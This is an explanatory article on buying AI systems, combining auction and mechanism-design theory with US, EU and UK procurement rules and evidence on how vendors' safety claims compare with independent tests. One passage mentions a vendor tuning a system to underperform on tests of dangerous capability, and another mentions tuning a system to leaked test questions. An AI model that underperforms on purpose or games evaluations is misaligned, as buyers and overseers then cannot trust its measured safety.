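# How Buyers Can Get Truthful Safety Information from Competing AI Vendors

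## What is a buyer trying to learn from AI vendors, and why might they not tell?

AI procurement is the purchase of artificial intelligence systems by governments, companies and other organisations, usually from outside vendors and often through a competitive tender. The buyer wants to know how well each system does its job, how often it makes harmful mistakes, and whether it can do anything dangerous. The vendors have most of this information, because they built or configured the systems and have watched them run on far more cases than the buyer has. The buyer therefore asks them, but their answers help decide who gets the contract, so every vendor has a reason to give the answer most likely to win, whether or not it is true. Economists have studied this problem for decades in auction theory and the wider field of mechanism design, mostly for purchases like roads and power supply.

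### How a tender works

Buyers sometimes choose a vendor on price alone. According to the City of Cincinnati's *Request for Proposal (RFP) Manual*, the city's basic method for purchases of $50,000 or more is an invitation to bid, and the contract generally goes to the vendor that meets every requirement at the lowest price. That works for products like road salt, but when offers differ in quality, the city can issue a request for proposals instead and weigh each offer's merits against its price.

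The City of Cupertino's *Cupertino Citywide AI Chatbot Solutions and Services Details* (2025), the public listing for a chatbot the Californian city wanted to buy, shows the steps clearly. In November 2025 the city published its request with a questionnaire about features, a software agreement and a service level agreement (which sets how well the service must perform). Twenty-two companies were listed as interested. Vendors had seven weeks to upload a proposal and, in a separate package, a price. State law kept city staff from opening either one before the deadline, so nobody at the city could tell one vendor what another had offered.

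The buyer then scores the proposals. The template for AI tenders in the DC Office of Contracting and Procurement's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025) allots up to 75 points to technical criteria and up to 25 to price, so most of the score depends on a proposal that the vendor writes about itself. The *Procurement Act 2023* requires British public bodies to describe how they will assess tenders and how much each criterion matters.

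Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, call such a formula a scoring rule, and a tender that runs on it a scoring auction. Vendors bid a price and a level of quality together, and the bid with the highest score wins. In the version they study,

score = φ(Q) − p,

where Q is the quality on offer, p is the price, and φ is the credit, in dollars or points, that the buyer has announced for each level of quality.

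A buyer could also hold what Asker and Cantillon call a beauty contest, in which it tells vendors that it cares about more than price, collects one offer from each, and takes the one it likes best. In a scoring auction, the buyer commits to a formula for scoring the offers. Asker and Cantillon think this commitment is essential when the formula differs from what the buyer wants, presumably because the buyer will be tempted to drop the formula once the bids are in. Public buyers can resist that temptation more easily because the call for tenders usually binds them by law.

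Once the winning vendor signs a contract, the buyer can hold the vendor only to what the contract contains. The DC Office of Contracting and Procurement therefore tells agencies that, before buying a tool, they should write down how they will measure its performance.

### A city and three vendors

Suppose a city wants an AI assistant to answer residents' questions about permits, benefits and refuse collection, and three vendors compete to supply it. An assistant's safety rate is the share of test cases it handles without a harmful error, such as telling a shopkeeper that an illegal practice is legal. The city values an assistant at $1,000,000 times its safety rate, so each percentage point is worth $10,000.

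| Vendor | True safety rate | Worth to the city | Vendor's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | $950,000 | $400,000 |
| B | 85% | $850,000 | $350,000 |
| C | 70% | $700,000 | $250,000 |

Only the vendors know the rates and the costs. If the city knew them too, it would choose A, whose system's value exceeds its cost by the most.

The sums are realistic. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that New York's chatbot for businesses cost nearly $600,000 for its foundations alone. The Markup's reporters had earlier found the chatbot telling businesses to break the law.

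Now suppose the city scores each bid as $1,000,000 times the claimed safety rate, minus the price. If C claims 95% when the true rate is 70%, its score rises by $250,000, as much as it costs C to supply the system, even though the software is the same. The city needs the claim to compare vendors, but the claim also helps determine which one gets paid. Real paperwork has the same double use. In interviews for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), vendors and officials described one disclosure form both as a showcase and as a tool for judging quality.

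### Facts, promises and forecasts

When a vendor writes "95% safe", it may mean any of three things, and each goes wrong in its own way.

It may be stating a fact about the system today: on some set of test cases, 5% of the answers contained a harmful error. That is true or false when the vendor writes it, and somebody else can repeat the test. It is still slipperier than it looks. New York's Office of Technology and Innovation told auditors that the city's chatbot was over 95% accurate. In the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the figure for August 2025 comes out between 84.8% and 92.7%. The auditors needed no new tests to get there. They divided by the number of questions that users had asked, where the office had divided by a count of recorded prompts. Dissatisfaction moved even further: the office put negative feedback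 at about 2.25% of all responses, while 50 of the 70 users who left a rating in July and August were unhappy. (The office was defending a project, not bidding for one, but a bidder has the same choice of denominators.)

Chance also affects a vendor's measured rate. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that a model which fails on one sample of cases may well pass on another. If vendor B, whose true rate is 85%, tested its system on 100 random cases, the measured rate would fall between about 78% and 92% in roughly 19 out of 20 such tests. In the running example, though, each vendor knows its true rate exactly.

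Or the vendor may promise that the assistant will handle 95% of cases safely over the next two years, and that the city will get some of its money back if it doesn't. A promise is neither true nor false on the day of signing. B, whose system is at 85% today, could make this promise in good faith if it meant to spend money on improving the system. C could make the same promise in bad faith if it expected that nobody would measure the result, or that it would be out of business by the time anyone did. The city needs to know whether the vendor can keep its promise and what happens if it doesn't.

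The third possibility is a forecast. The vendor has run the system elsewhere and thinks it will probably reach 95% with this city's residents and by-laws. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, gives the stability of a custom software system as an example of quality that often stays uncertain until long after the contract is in force. A vendor can miss a forecast without having lied. If it honestly gives itself an 80% chance of hitting a target, it should miss one time in five. An honest vendor reports the odds it believes, and a single outcome is weak evidence of what those odds were.

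The law deals with the three unevenly. Under the *Procurement Act 2023*, an authority must exclude a supplier if its misleading information has given it an unfair advantage that only exclusion would remove. That rule is much easier to apply to a doctored test result than to optimism.

A vendor can overstate all three kinds of statement by claiming something better than what it knows or believes to be true. For useful capability and safety, "better" means a higher number, but for dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, it means a lower one. A vendor may want to underreport dangerous capability because an honest report could bring extra tests, restrictions or a refused licence. Singh and colleagues model a closely related case, in which a provider that fails a regulator's standard gains by appearing to meet it.

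How much a test can show depends on the direction in which a vendor might mislead. A high score for useful capability is hard to fake if the tasks are new and nobody leaked them. A low score for a dangerous skill proves much less. The system may lack the skill, but the vendor may also have tuned it to underperform, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to elicit it. Safety rates fall in between, since a vendor can raise one just by choosing easy cases. For a city's chatbot, the main worry is overstated safety, which is the problem vendors A, B and C represent.

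### Rules that make honesty pay

Economists use the term "private information" for what a vendor knows and the buyer doesn't. For AI systems, Singh and colleagues list the choice of datasets, the model's architecture and weights, and the training procedure. In the running example, each vendor's private information is only two numbers, a rate and a cost.

The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2007 economics prize uses the sale of a piano to explain why people misreport what only they know. Erika owns the piano, Peter might buy it, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Each writes down a price, and if Peter's is higher than Erika's, they trade halfway between the two. If both wrote down their true valuations, they would trade exactly when the piano was worth more to Peter. But Erika does better by asking somewhat more than her true valuation, because she loses only sales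 that would have earned her almost nothing and gets a higher price on all the others. Peter writes down less than his true valuation for the same reason. If each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $1,000, the best they can do is trade only when the piano is worth at least $250 more to him than to her.

Erika risks losing the sale when she exaggerates, because her price may be too high. Vendor C is more likely to win if it inflates its safety rate, and it faces no penalty until somebody tests the system and charges it for the difference. So the buyer has a harder time getting the truth about quality than Peter has with the piano.

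Mechanism design is the study of what the Nobel Prize's *Mechanism design theory* calls "the best rules of the game" for a given objective. Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed in advance, turns the messages into an outcome. In a tender, the bids are the messages, and the scoring rule and contract terms turn them into a winner and a payment. Vendors will send whatever messages suit them, so the designer has to influence them through the rule. A procedure is incentive compatible if no vendor gains by misreporting.

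Sometimes the rule can sort vendors without anyone questioning them. Singh and colleagues analyse a scheme in which a provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence that ties the price it may charge to its system's test results. If the licences are well chosen, a provider that knows its system falls short expects to earn less than the fee, so it stays out.

The number of possible mechanisms is endless, but the revelation principle makes the search manageable. Allan Gibbard formulated it in 1973, and Myerson and others later extended it. It states that if any mechanism can achieve an outcome, so can a procedure that asks each participant for its private information and makes the truth its best answer. Suppose each vendor in a complicated tender has a perfectly loyal agent, who asks for the vendor's true rate and cost and then bids as well as possible on its behalf. The vendor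 has no reason to lie to the agent, because a lie would only make the agent bid worse. If the agents become part of the tender itself, vendors report truthfully to it and the outcome is the same as before. Vendors may still lie in real tenders. The principle is most useful for showing what no tender can achieve. If no truthful procedure could get the city vendor A at an acceptable price, no other form of bidding could either.

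*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) notes that the principle can fail under partial verification, where the truth limits what a participant can do or say. Suppose a quick check exposes any claim more than 20 points above the true rate, and the city would accept A or B but wants to exclude C. It can announce that it will consider only vendors claiming 95%. A can make that claim honestly and B can make it by lying, but the check would catch C. If the city instead requires truthful claims, it must accept B's honest claim of 85%, which C can also make without being caught. The city can therefore exclude C and keep both A and B only by letting B exaggerate. This problem matters for AI because claims about AI systems can usually be checked in part.

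### When the contract cannot pin quality down

It would be simpler for the city if it could write a 95% safety rate into the contract and sue over any shortfall. Quality is contractible if a contract can specify it and a court can enforce it. A delivery date is contractible, but a safety rate is contractible only if the parties agree on the test cases, what counts as harmful, who does the grading, and which version of the system they mean, since the vendor may update it every month. Zhang notes that at signing, quality is often at least partly unobservable to the buyer or unverifiable in court.

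If the claims are unreliable and the contract can't enforce them, the city might buy on price alone. *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2022) notes that the sellers who bid most aggressively may then be the low-quality ones, since shoddy materials and less-qualified workers are cheap. This is adverse selection, in which the tender picks the worse suppliers because the buyer cannot tell them apart. Some vendors are cheap because they are efficient, but among A, B and C, the safer systems cost more. If the city buys on price alone, C can bid as low as $250,000, which neither A nor B can match without a loss.

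Many buyers protect themselves by rejecting suspiciously low bids. Under the *Procurement Act 2023*, a British authority may do so, but it must first let the supplier show that it can perform the contract at that price. If the contract doesn't specify a safety rate, C would pass, because it can deliver its 70%-safe system for $250,000.

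## What are vendors asked to disclose, and what do they say?

The city could ask each vendor for its safety rate and the evidence behind it before comparing prices. Governments have begun telling their agencies to ask AI vendors for this kind of information. A vendor risks very little by exaggerating if the agency only files the answers. The agency can trust the answers more if it runs the system and compares the results with the vendor's claim, because a vendor that exaggerates may then get caught.

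### American federal rules

Federal agencies in the United States follow *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum better known as M-25-22. It comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for agencies on the president's behalf. The memorandum covers tenders issued since the end of September 2025, except those for national security systems or common commercial products with built-in AI features, such as word processors.

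OMB requires agencies to test the systems on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" when they evaluate proposals, while catching a false claim can still change who wins. But it sets no minimum number of test cases and doesn't define what is practicable, so an agency with little time or expertise could just read the proposals and test nothing. OMB also encourages agencies to ask for demonstrations and tests earlier, during market research, in conditions close to those in which the system will be used.

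The rules for the period after the award are more specific. The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter. In any independent evaluation, the agency must use data it defined itself. The data should resemble what the system handles in daily use, and the vendor should not have access to them.

The test can mislead the city if either condition fails. If vendor C had the city's test questions in advance, it could tune its assistant to answer exactly those and score 95%, while residents still got a system that is 70% safe. If the questions were much easier than the ones residents ask, C could score 95% without any tuning.

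As a less strict option, OMB lets an agency have the vendor run the tests "when most appropriate", as long as the agency monitors them closely and obtains results detailed enough for somebody else to verify or reproduce, "if practicable". An agency that did this and never repeated a test would be relying on the vendor's word again. Still, lying is riskier for a vendor that has to hand over its test cases and outputs rather than just a percentage.

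Some of the information vendors must supply is purely descriptive. For "high-impact" uses, such as systems whose output largely determines whether someone gets housing, credit or a job, agencies should obtain enough information from the vendor to complete an impact assessment. The agency writes the assessment, but much of the information in it comes from the company that wants the contract.

In December 2025 the White House added a second set of requirements, this one for large language models, the AI behind chatbots. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, carries out an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". The news site ExecutiveGov summarises the two principles as truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. An agency must get enough information from the vendor to judge whether a model complies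 with them.

According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, materials to help users, and a model, system or data card. The card is a short standard document that describes how the developer trained the system, what risks it found and how the model scored on benchmarks. ExecutiveGov adds that agencies must also ask for a way for users to send feedback. The White House guidance expires on December 11, 2027.

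The benchmark scores are the nearest thing on this list to a safety rate. The vendor supplies them, but an agency can check them using its testing powers under M-25-22. Agencies must also let staff report outputs that violate the principles, which produces some evidence the vendor didn't write. OMB advises agencies not to demand a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. This protects the vendor's most valuable secret, and a buyer that mainly wants a safety rate loses little, because it can measure one by putting questions to the system and grading the answers.

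### A contract clause with a right to test

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies buy through, has gone further by writing testing into a standard contract clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA drafted the clause over two rounds of public comment and issued it as a deviation from its existing regulations, effective October 19, 2026. Formal rulemaking is still to come. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause applies when an agency buys a product that handles government data and has a language model as a material feature, such as a chatbot or an agent.

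The government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and it may suspend use of the model at any time. Will notes that under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the contractor fixed the problem.

Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the government can run its benchmarks on the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for its users. This matters for honest testing because a vendor's demonstration may run on a separate copy with different settings, and the result may not carry over to the service that the agency's staff use. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for testing the live system, so an agency could have the right to test but no convenient way to do it. Zava suggests trying out the testing process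 during a pilot.

GSA has given agencies the right to test but does not require them to use it. The right also applies only after the vendor has won the contract. Expecting a test after the award may lead a vendor to bid more honestly, depending on how likely the agency is to run one and the consequences of a bad result.

The contractor's own duties are mostly to try and to report. It must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. A court could ask whether the contractor tried, but the clause sets no numerical threshold, such as a 95% safety rate. To show that they comply, contractors pass the clause's duties on to subcontractors, collect attestations from them, document their own due diligence, and keep the records on file.

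The system may also change after the agency has tested it. If a change materially weakens the model's safeguards, truthfulness or performance, or makes it more biased, the contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government. The notice must describe how the contractor evaluated the change and what harm it found. But as Zava points out, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may hear of it only once the weaker version is running. A contractor that tests less will also find fewer of these changes to report.

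Before a contractor replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. The agency could then run the same cases through both. However, many contractors build on someone else's model. If the owner retires that model, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available.

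For systems that carry out tasks in several steps, the contractor must also provide a summary of the steps and the sources the system consulted, to the extent that the system records them. An agency can use these records to trace how a harmful answer came about. GSA warns in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

Contractors won some protections during the drafting. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says the June draft let them keep trade secrets out of the documentation they had to provide. Will reports that if the government ends an order for cause, GSA's final text caps what the contractor owes towards decommissioning the system at 25% of the order's value.

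### European and British guidance

In Europe, public buyers can copy or adapt ready-made clauses for their own contracts. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, a light version for other systems, and a commentary. A community of public buyers published the first edition in September 2023. Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* dates the current edition to March 5, 2025, and stresses that the clauses are non-binding.

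Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems* says the light version of the clauses covers transparency, risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity, and encourages suppliers to provide technical documentation, user instructions and logs. A log of real conversations is better evidence than a brochure, but someone still has to read it and grade the answers, so a buyer that adopts the clauses needs to plan for that work.

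Sanchez-Graells similarly complains in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the 2025 update mostly tidied up the cross-references to the AI Act, and that the new commentary gives little guidance on how to put the clauses into operation or fit them into the rest of a contract. Putting them into operation is the hard part for a city trying to decide whether an assistant is 95% or 70% safe, because it would have to specify the test cases and the grading in its own contract documents.

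British guidance also relies mainly on questions. The Cabinet Office's Procurement Policy Note 017, issued in February 2025, suggests that authorities ask bidders whether they used AI to write their tenders and whether AI is part of the service they are offering. Authorities do not score the answers, which are for information only. If a tender looks doubtful, the note advises the authority to ask for clarification or supporting evidence, which checks the paperwork but only sometimes the system. Central government departments also publish records of certain algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The department writes the record, but if it bought the system, it has to get many of the technical details from the supplier.

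A British authority can ask for more, for instance by making performance on a hidden set of questions one of its award criteria.

### What 39 vendors wrote

The GovAI Coalition, which American cities and states formed in 2023, wrote a standard disclosure form for vendors called the AI FactSheet. It has 23 open-ended questions about what the system does, what data trained it, how well it performs and who oversees it. More than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors have used the form. The coalition keeps completed forms in a searchable registry, and filling one in has become an early step for vendors that want to join the coalition or sell to its members. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, and leave each government to judge the quality of the answers.

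Kuehnert and colleagues collected 39 completed forms, some public and some restricted, as of October 2025. They graded the forms using four categories from a rubric by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. Two researchers separately gave each form 1 for minimal disclosure, 2 for partial or 3 for substantive, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies, for about 20 hours in total, asking what they wanted from the form. Interviewees saw it as a showcase, a quality check and a way to build long-term working relationships.

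Vendors did best at explaining what their product is for and where it shouldn't be used, with 16 of the 39 forms earning the top mark of 3. On training data, seven forms earned a 3, ten earned a 2, and 22 got the lowest mark. One vendor with the lowest mark wrote only that the data had been "collected with proprietary methods", and another that the training set held "tens of thousands of images". Forms that earned a 2 typically named a kind of data, such as public government webpages, without saying which governments' pages.

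The vendors' answers about evaluation were just as poor. Again 22 forms got the lowest mark, and 21 gave no performance results. (In one passage, the researchers put the number of lowest marks at 21.) Of those 21 vendors, 18 named a measure of performance without supplying a number. Others gave a number without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used a publicly available dataset, so an outsider could not rerun them or compare two products on the same cases.

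TechBetter's *New research*, a summary by one of the study's co-authors, quotes a vendor whose chatbot "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests" and on customer feedback. Vendors A and C could both make that claim. It contains no safety rate, so the city couldn't use it to tell them apart, and nobody could later prove it wrong.

Some vendors answered a different question from the one on the form. One vendor, asked for performance evaluations, reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". That figure may interest a city manager, but it doesn't measure how accurate the reports are.

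### Why vendors leave things out

The vendors in the interviews had reasons for saying little, and not all of them were about hiding a bad product.

Vendors were careful about what they disclosed, partly because of public-records law. In the United States, what a company writes to a government agency may be open to anyone who files a request, including competitors. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the Freedom of Information Act. Vendors didn't want competitors to read about their prompts, fine-tuning or internal rules of thumb, and another described its methods as "our edge". Legal risk made vendors even more careful, especially small firms without their own lawyers.

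These worries explain some of the gaps better than others. A description of how a vendor fine-tunes its model could help a competitor copy it. A competitor would probably learn much less from the error rate on 500 test questions, though it could use the number in advertising against the vendor. A vendor might reasonably fear that too, particularly if its rivals leave the box blank. But a vendor that withholds its error rate to protect its sales is withholding the kind of information the city wants.

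Vendors also said they couldn't answer some of the questions. Many build their product on another company's large model, and they don't know what data trained it or how it works inside. One suggestion was for the form to offer standard answers about the most common models, since "everyone is using GPT". Not knowing the underlying model is a good excuse for leaving out training data but a weaker one for leaving out performance, because a vendor can test its finished product without knowing anything about that model.

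Several public officials wanted to know about training data and whether the vendor would keep training its system on city data. Others didn't want technical detail and cared only whether the product solved their problem. Agencies often fell back on certificates such as SOC 2 and the ISO standards, which give some information about a company's general practices, but no comparable certificate covers how a model behaves.

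Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works best as the start of a relationship. Officials can follow up on vague answers. If a vendor writes that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", the city can ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system. One official recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect but useful answer because it knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'". A vendor who took part had found that sharing more with state and local governments brought better opportunities. TechBetter therefore advises agencies to judge a form on whether it is informative enough to begin a conversation.

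This is consistent with the interviews but harder to fit into a competitive tender. In Cupertino, city staff couldn't open the proposals until the deadline had passed. A city choosing between rivals also has to treat them alike, which leaves limited room for a long, candid exchange with one of them. And vendor C gains from candour only if it expects the city to reward it for admitting to 70%, but the city's scoring formula would take away $250,000 worth of points instead. The researchers recommend adding independent audits, pilots and system tests to the conversations, and they tell the coalition not to base a quality certificate on the form alone.

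Their study measures how much vendors disclose, but it can't show how much of that is true because nobody tested the 39 systems. A vendor could have earned a 3 for a detailed account full of invented results, while a vendor with an excellent system would have earned a 1 for leaving the box empty. Leaving out a result is also different from overstating it, since the 21 vendors that gave no performance results made no numerical claim that a test could contradict. The researchers explicitly decline to infer bad faith from omissions.

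The vendors in the sample had chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme, and the researchers recruited interviewees partly through people active in it, so the typical vendor may well be less forthcoming. But the same vendor might say more in a confidential proposal than on a form its competitors can read, and the study covers only the form.

### Vendors' figures and independent tests

Checking whether vendors' claims are true requires independent testing. Outsiders have tested a few commercial systems, and some of the gaps between claims and results are large.

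The best-known case, which predates today's chatbots, is a model sold by Epic, an American company that supplies hospitals with patient-record software. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often it gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

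Regulators have punished companies for plainly false claims about AI, but a gap like this one can arise without any false statement. When the team also counted scores that the model produced up to three hours after sepsis had set in, its result rose to 0.80, within Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83. Warnings that late are much less useful to doctors. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before they rely on it. Even if that is right, hospitals would have needed to know how much tuning Epic's figures required and how late a score could come and still be counted.

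Law firms have had a similar problem with research tools built on language models. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its product. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) put about 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. LexisNexis's slogan and the researchers' count could both be accurate, because the slogan was about the links, and links can lead to real but irrelevant cases. A lawyer deciding whether to buy the tool would care more about the answers.

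A vendor may also test a different system from the one it sells. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When OpenAI released the model the following April, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, tested it and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a stronger set-up around the model, or a different selection of problems. The released o3 also differed from the version that OpenAI had previewed. GSA would expose a gap like this if it used its right to test systems as deployed.

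## When does a scoring auction make vendors bid honestly?

Suppose for now that the city can measure a safety rate as easily as it can count days of delay, so no vendor can promise one rate and deliver a lower one without being caught. Each vendor still knows what its system costs, and the city doesn't. A scoring auction can get vendors to reveal these costs, and in one version a vendor can do no better than bid its true cost, whatever its rivals do.

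### How a vendor chooses quality and price

The standard model comes from Yeon-Koo Che's *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993). A buyer who gets quality q at price p gains V(q) − p, where V(q) is what that quality is worth to the buyer. Supplying it costs a vendor c(q, θ). Only the vendor knows θ, which measures how expensive quality is for it to supply. The scoring rule is again a credit for quality minus the price, s(q) − p. The buyer can set the credit s(q) equal to V(q) or announce a different one.

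Vendors in this model choose their quality, for instance by deciding how much to spend on filters and human review. Each one therefore has to pick a quality and a price together while guessing what its rivals will offer. Luckily for the vendor, the problem splits in two. If it wants to reach some score t, it must set its price at s(q) − t, so its profit from winning is

p − c(q, θ) = s(q) − c(q, θ) − t.

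The target t only subtracts a constant, so the quality that maximises s(q) − c(q, θ) is the best choice for every target.

Suppose vendor B could improve on its 85%, and the next three percentage points would cost it $4,000, $7,000 and $12,000. The city credits $10,000 a point, so B can add a point, raise its price by $10,000 and keep the same score. It gains $6,000 on the first point and $3,000 on the second, but would lose $2,000 on the third, so it stops at 87%. B would stop there whether it faced one weak rival or ten strong ones, because competition affects only the price it asks.

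The maximum of s(q) − c(q, θ) is also the highest score the vendor can offer without making a loss. We call this the vendor's best score, k. A vendor that wins and must deliver a score of t earns k − t.

### What the winner has to deliver

In a first-score auction, the winner delivers exactly what it bid. *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* (2024) describes this format as the most common way to run such purchases. A vendor that bid its best score would make no profit, so it asks for more than its cost, by an amount that depends on what it expects its rivals to bid.

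In a second-score auction, the winner only has to match the score of the best losing bid. Each vendor should therefore bid its best score, k. If the highest rival score is r, a vendor that wins earns k − r, whatever it bid. Its bid only decides whether it wins, and bidding k makes it win exactly when r is below k, which is when winning is profitable. A higher bid changes the result only if r lies between k and the bid, and then the vendor wins a contract that loses money. A lower bid changes the result only if r lies between the bid and k, and then the vendor misses a profitable contract. Economists call this strategy dominant because it is at least as good as any other, whatever the rivals do.

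In the running example, suppose the safety rates are again fixed, the city knows them, and it credits each system with its full worth. A's best score is $950,000 − $400,000 = $550,000. B's is $500,000 and C's is $450,000. All three bid those scores and A wins. A has to match B's $500,000, so the city pays it $950,000 − $500,000 = $450,000. A earns $50,000 and the city gains $500,000.

No vendor can do better by bidding differently. If A asked for $430,000 instead of its cost of $400,000, it would still win and receive $450,000. If it asked for $460,000, its score would fall to $490,000 and B would win. B could beat A by bidding a score of $560,000, but it would then have to match A's score of $550,000, so it would receive $300,000 for a system that costs it $350,000.

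A first-score auction may well produce the same price. Suppose each vendor thinks that every rival's best score is equally likely to fall anywhere between $400,000 and $600,000. In equilibrium, where no vendor gains by changing its strategy alone, each vendor assumes its strongest rival is weaker than itself and bids the score it expects that rival to have. For A that score is $500,000, so it asks for $450,000. The prices match exactly only because of the numbers in this example. If B's best score had been $530,000, A would still have received $450,000 in the first-score auction but only $420,000 in the second-score one.

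On average, though, the two versions are equally good for the buyer. Che proved this for vendors with one private cost and a buyer who credits quality at its true value. Asker and Cantillon extended the proof to vendors with several private costs and to other ways of crediting quality, provided that both auctions use the same scoring rule, the rule is linear in price, and both auctions choose the same winner and leave the weakest possible vendor with the same profit.

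Vendors don't have to guess in the second-score version, and the city learns from the losing bids what its alternatives would have cost. One weakness is that the winner's payment depends on another vendor's bid. If A could persuade B not to bid, A would only have to match C's $450,000, and the city would pay A $50,000 more.

Che also studied a second-preferred-offer auction, in which the winner must match the price and quality of the best losing bid, not just its score. This works in Che's model because a vendor with lower costs can supply any level of quality more cheaply than its rivals. It can fail badly when each vendor's system is fixed. A would have to supply an 85% assistant for B's price of $350,000, but its only system costs $400,000.

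### Why the buyer may want to undervalue quality

Che found that a buyer like the city can usually do better by crediting a percentage point with less than it is worth, because generous credit for quality also raises the winner's profit.

In a separate example, two vendors offer the same basic assistant, and each can choose to make it safer by x percentage points. This costs the efficient vendor $250x² and the other vendor $500x². Each point is worth $10,000 to the city, which runs a second-score auction and considers crediting only $8,000 per point. The efficient vendor wins whether the city credits $8,000 or the full $10,000.

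| | Credit of $10,000 a point | Credit of $8,000 a point |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement supplied | 20 points | 16 points |
| Loser's best score | $50,000 | $32,000 |
| Price the city pays | $150,000 | $96,000 |
| Winner's profit | $50,000 | $32,000 |
| City's gain | $50,000 | $64,000 |

The efficient vendor's advantage over its competitor grows with the amount of quality the city asks for, and that advantage is the winner's profit. Asking for less quality therefore reduces the winner's profit. This leaves the city $14,000 better off, but the city and the winner together are $4,000 worse off, because the winner doesn't make four points of improvement that would have been worth more than they cost.

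The city doesn't know beforehand whether the vendors will differ. The lower credit would cost it $4,000 if both turned out to be efficient and $2,000 if both were inefficient. If each vendor is equally likely to be either type, the city gains $5,500 on average.

The city gets this gain only if it sticks to its formula after seeing the bids, and it will be tempted not to. The winner has offered 16 points. Four more would cost the vendor $36,000 and are worth $40,000 to the city, so both sides would like to renegotiate. But if vendors expect this, they will treat the credit as $10,000 a point from the start, and the gain disappears. In Che's analysis, the only credible scoring rule for a buyer that can't commit is its true valuation. The three kinds of auction then give the buyer the same expected gain, but the first-score and second-score versions produce more quality than it would have chosen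 if it could commit.

No procurement law requires private buyers to follow their scoring formula, so Asker and Cantillon suggest that they sign a contract with the bidders beforehand, with an independent auditor to check that the buyer applied the formula. A company that buys often also has reason to follow its formula to protect its reputation.

### When vendors differ in more than one way

Real vendors differ in several costs at once. One may make a basic product cheaply but find it expensive to improve, while another has the reverse. Che's single number θ can't describe both differences. Assuming that vendors differ in only one number also has the awkward implication that all their offers would lie along a single curve of price against quality.

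Asker and Cantillon allow any number of private costs and show that a vendor's best score k, which they call its pseudotype, still contains everything that matters for bidding. A vendor with a 75% safety rate and a cost of $200,000 is very different from A, but its best score is also $550,000, so it has the same reason to bid aggressively and the same chance of winning. The city can therefore analyse a complicated tender as an ordinary auction in which each bidder has one private number.

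This simplification needs two conditions. The score must be linear in price, and a vendor must not be able to infer anything about another vendor's costs from its own. The second condition is doubtful for AI, where many vendors build on the same few models and pay the same companies for them. If one of those companies raises its prices, vendor A can guess that vendor B's costs have gone up too. This complicates first-score bidding, because two vendors with the same best score may expect different competition. The second-score auction is less affected, since bidding k is right whatever a vendor believes about the others.

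The case for undervaluing quality is also weaker when vendors have several private costs. In *Procurement when price and quality matter*, Asker and Cantillon (2010) derive the best possible procedure when vendors have a private fixed cost and a private cost per unit of quality, each either high or low. This procedure still tends to ask for less quality from vendors that find it expensive, but it also changes how often each type wins, and they find no systematic bias against quality overall. The details depend on the number of vendors and the exact probability of each type, so a city would rarely know enough to set it up, and no simple auction reproduces it.

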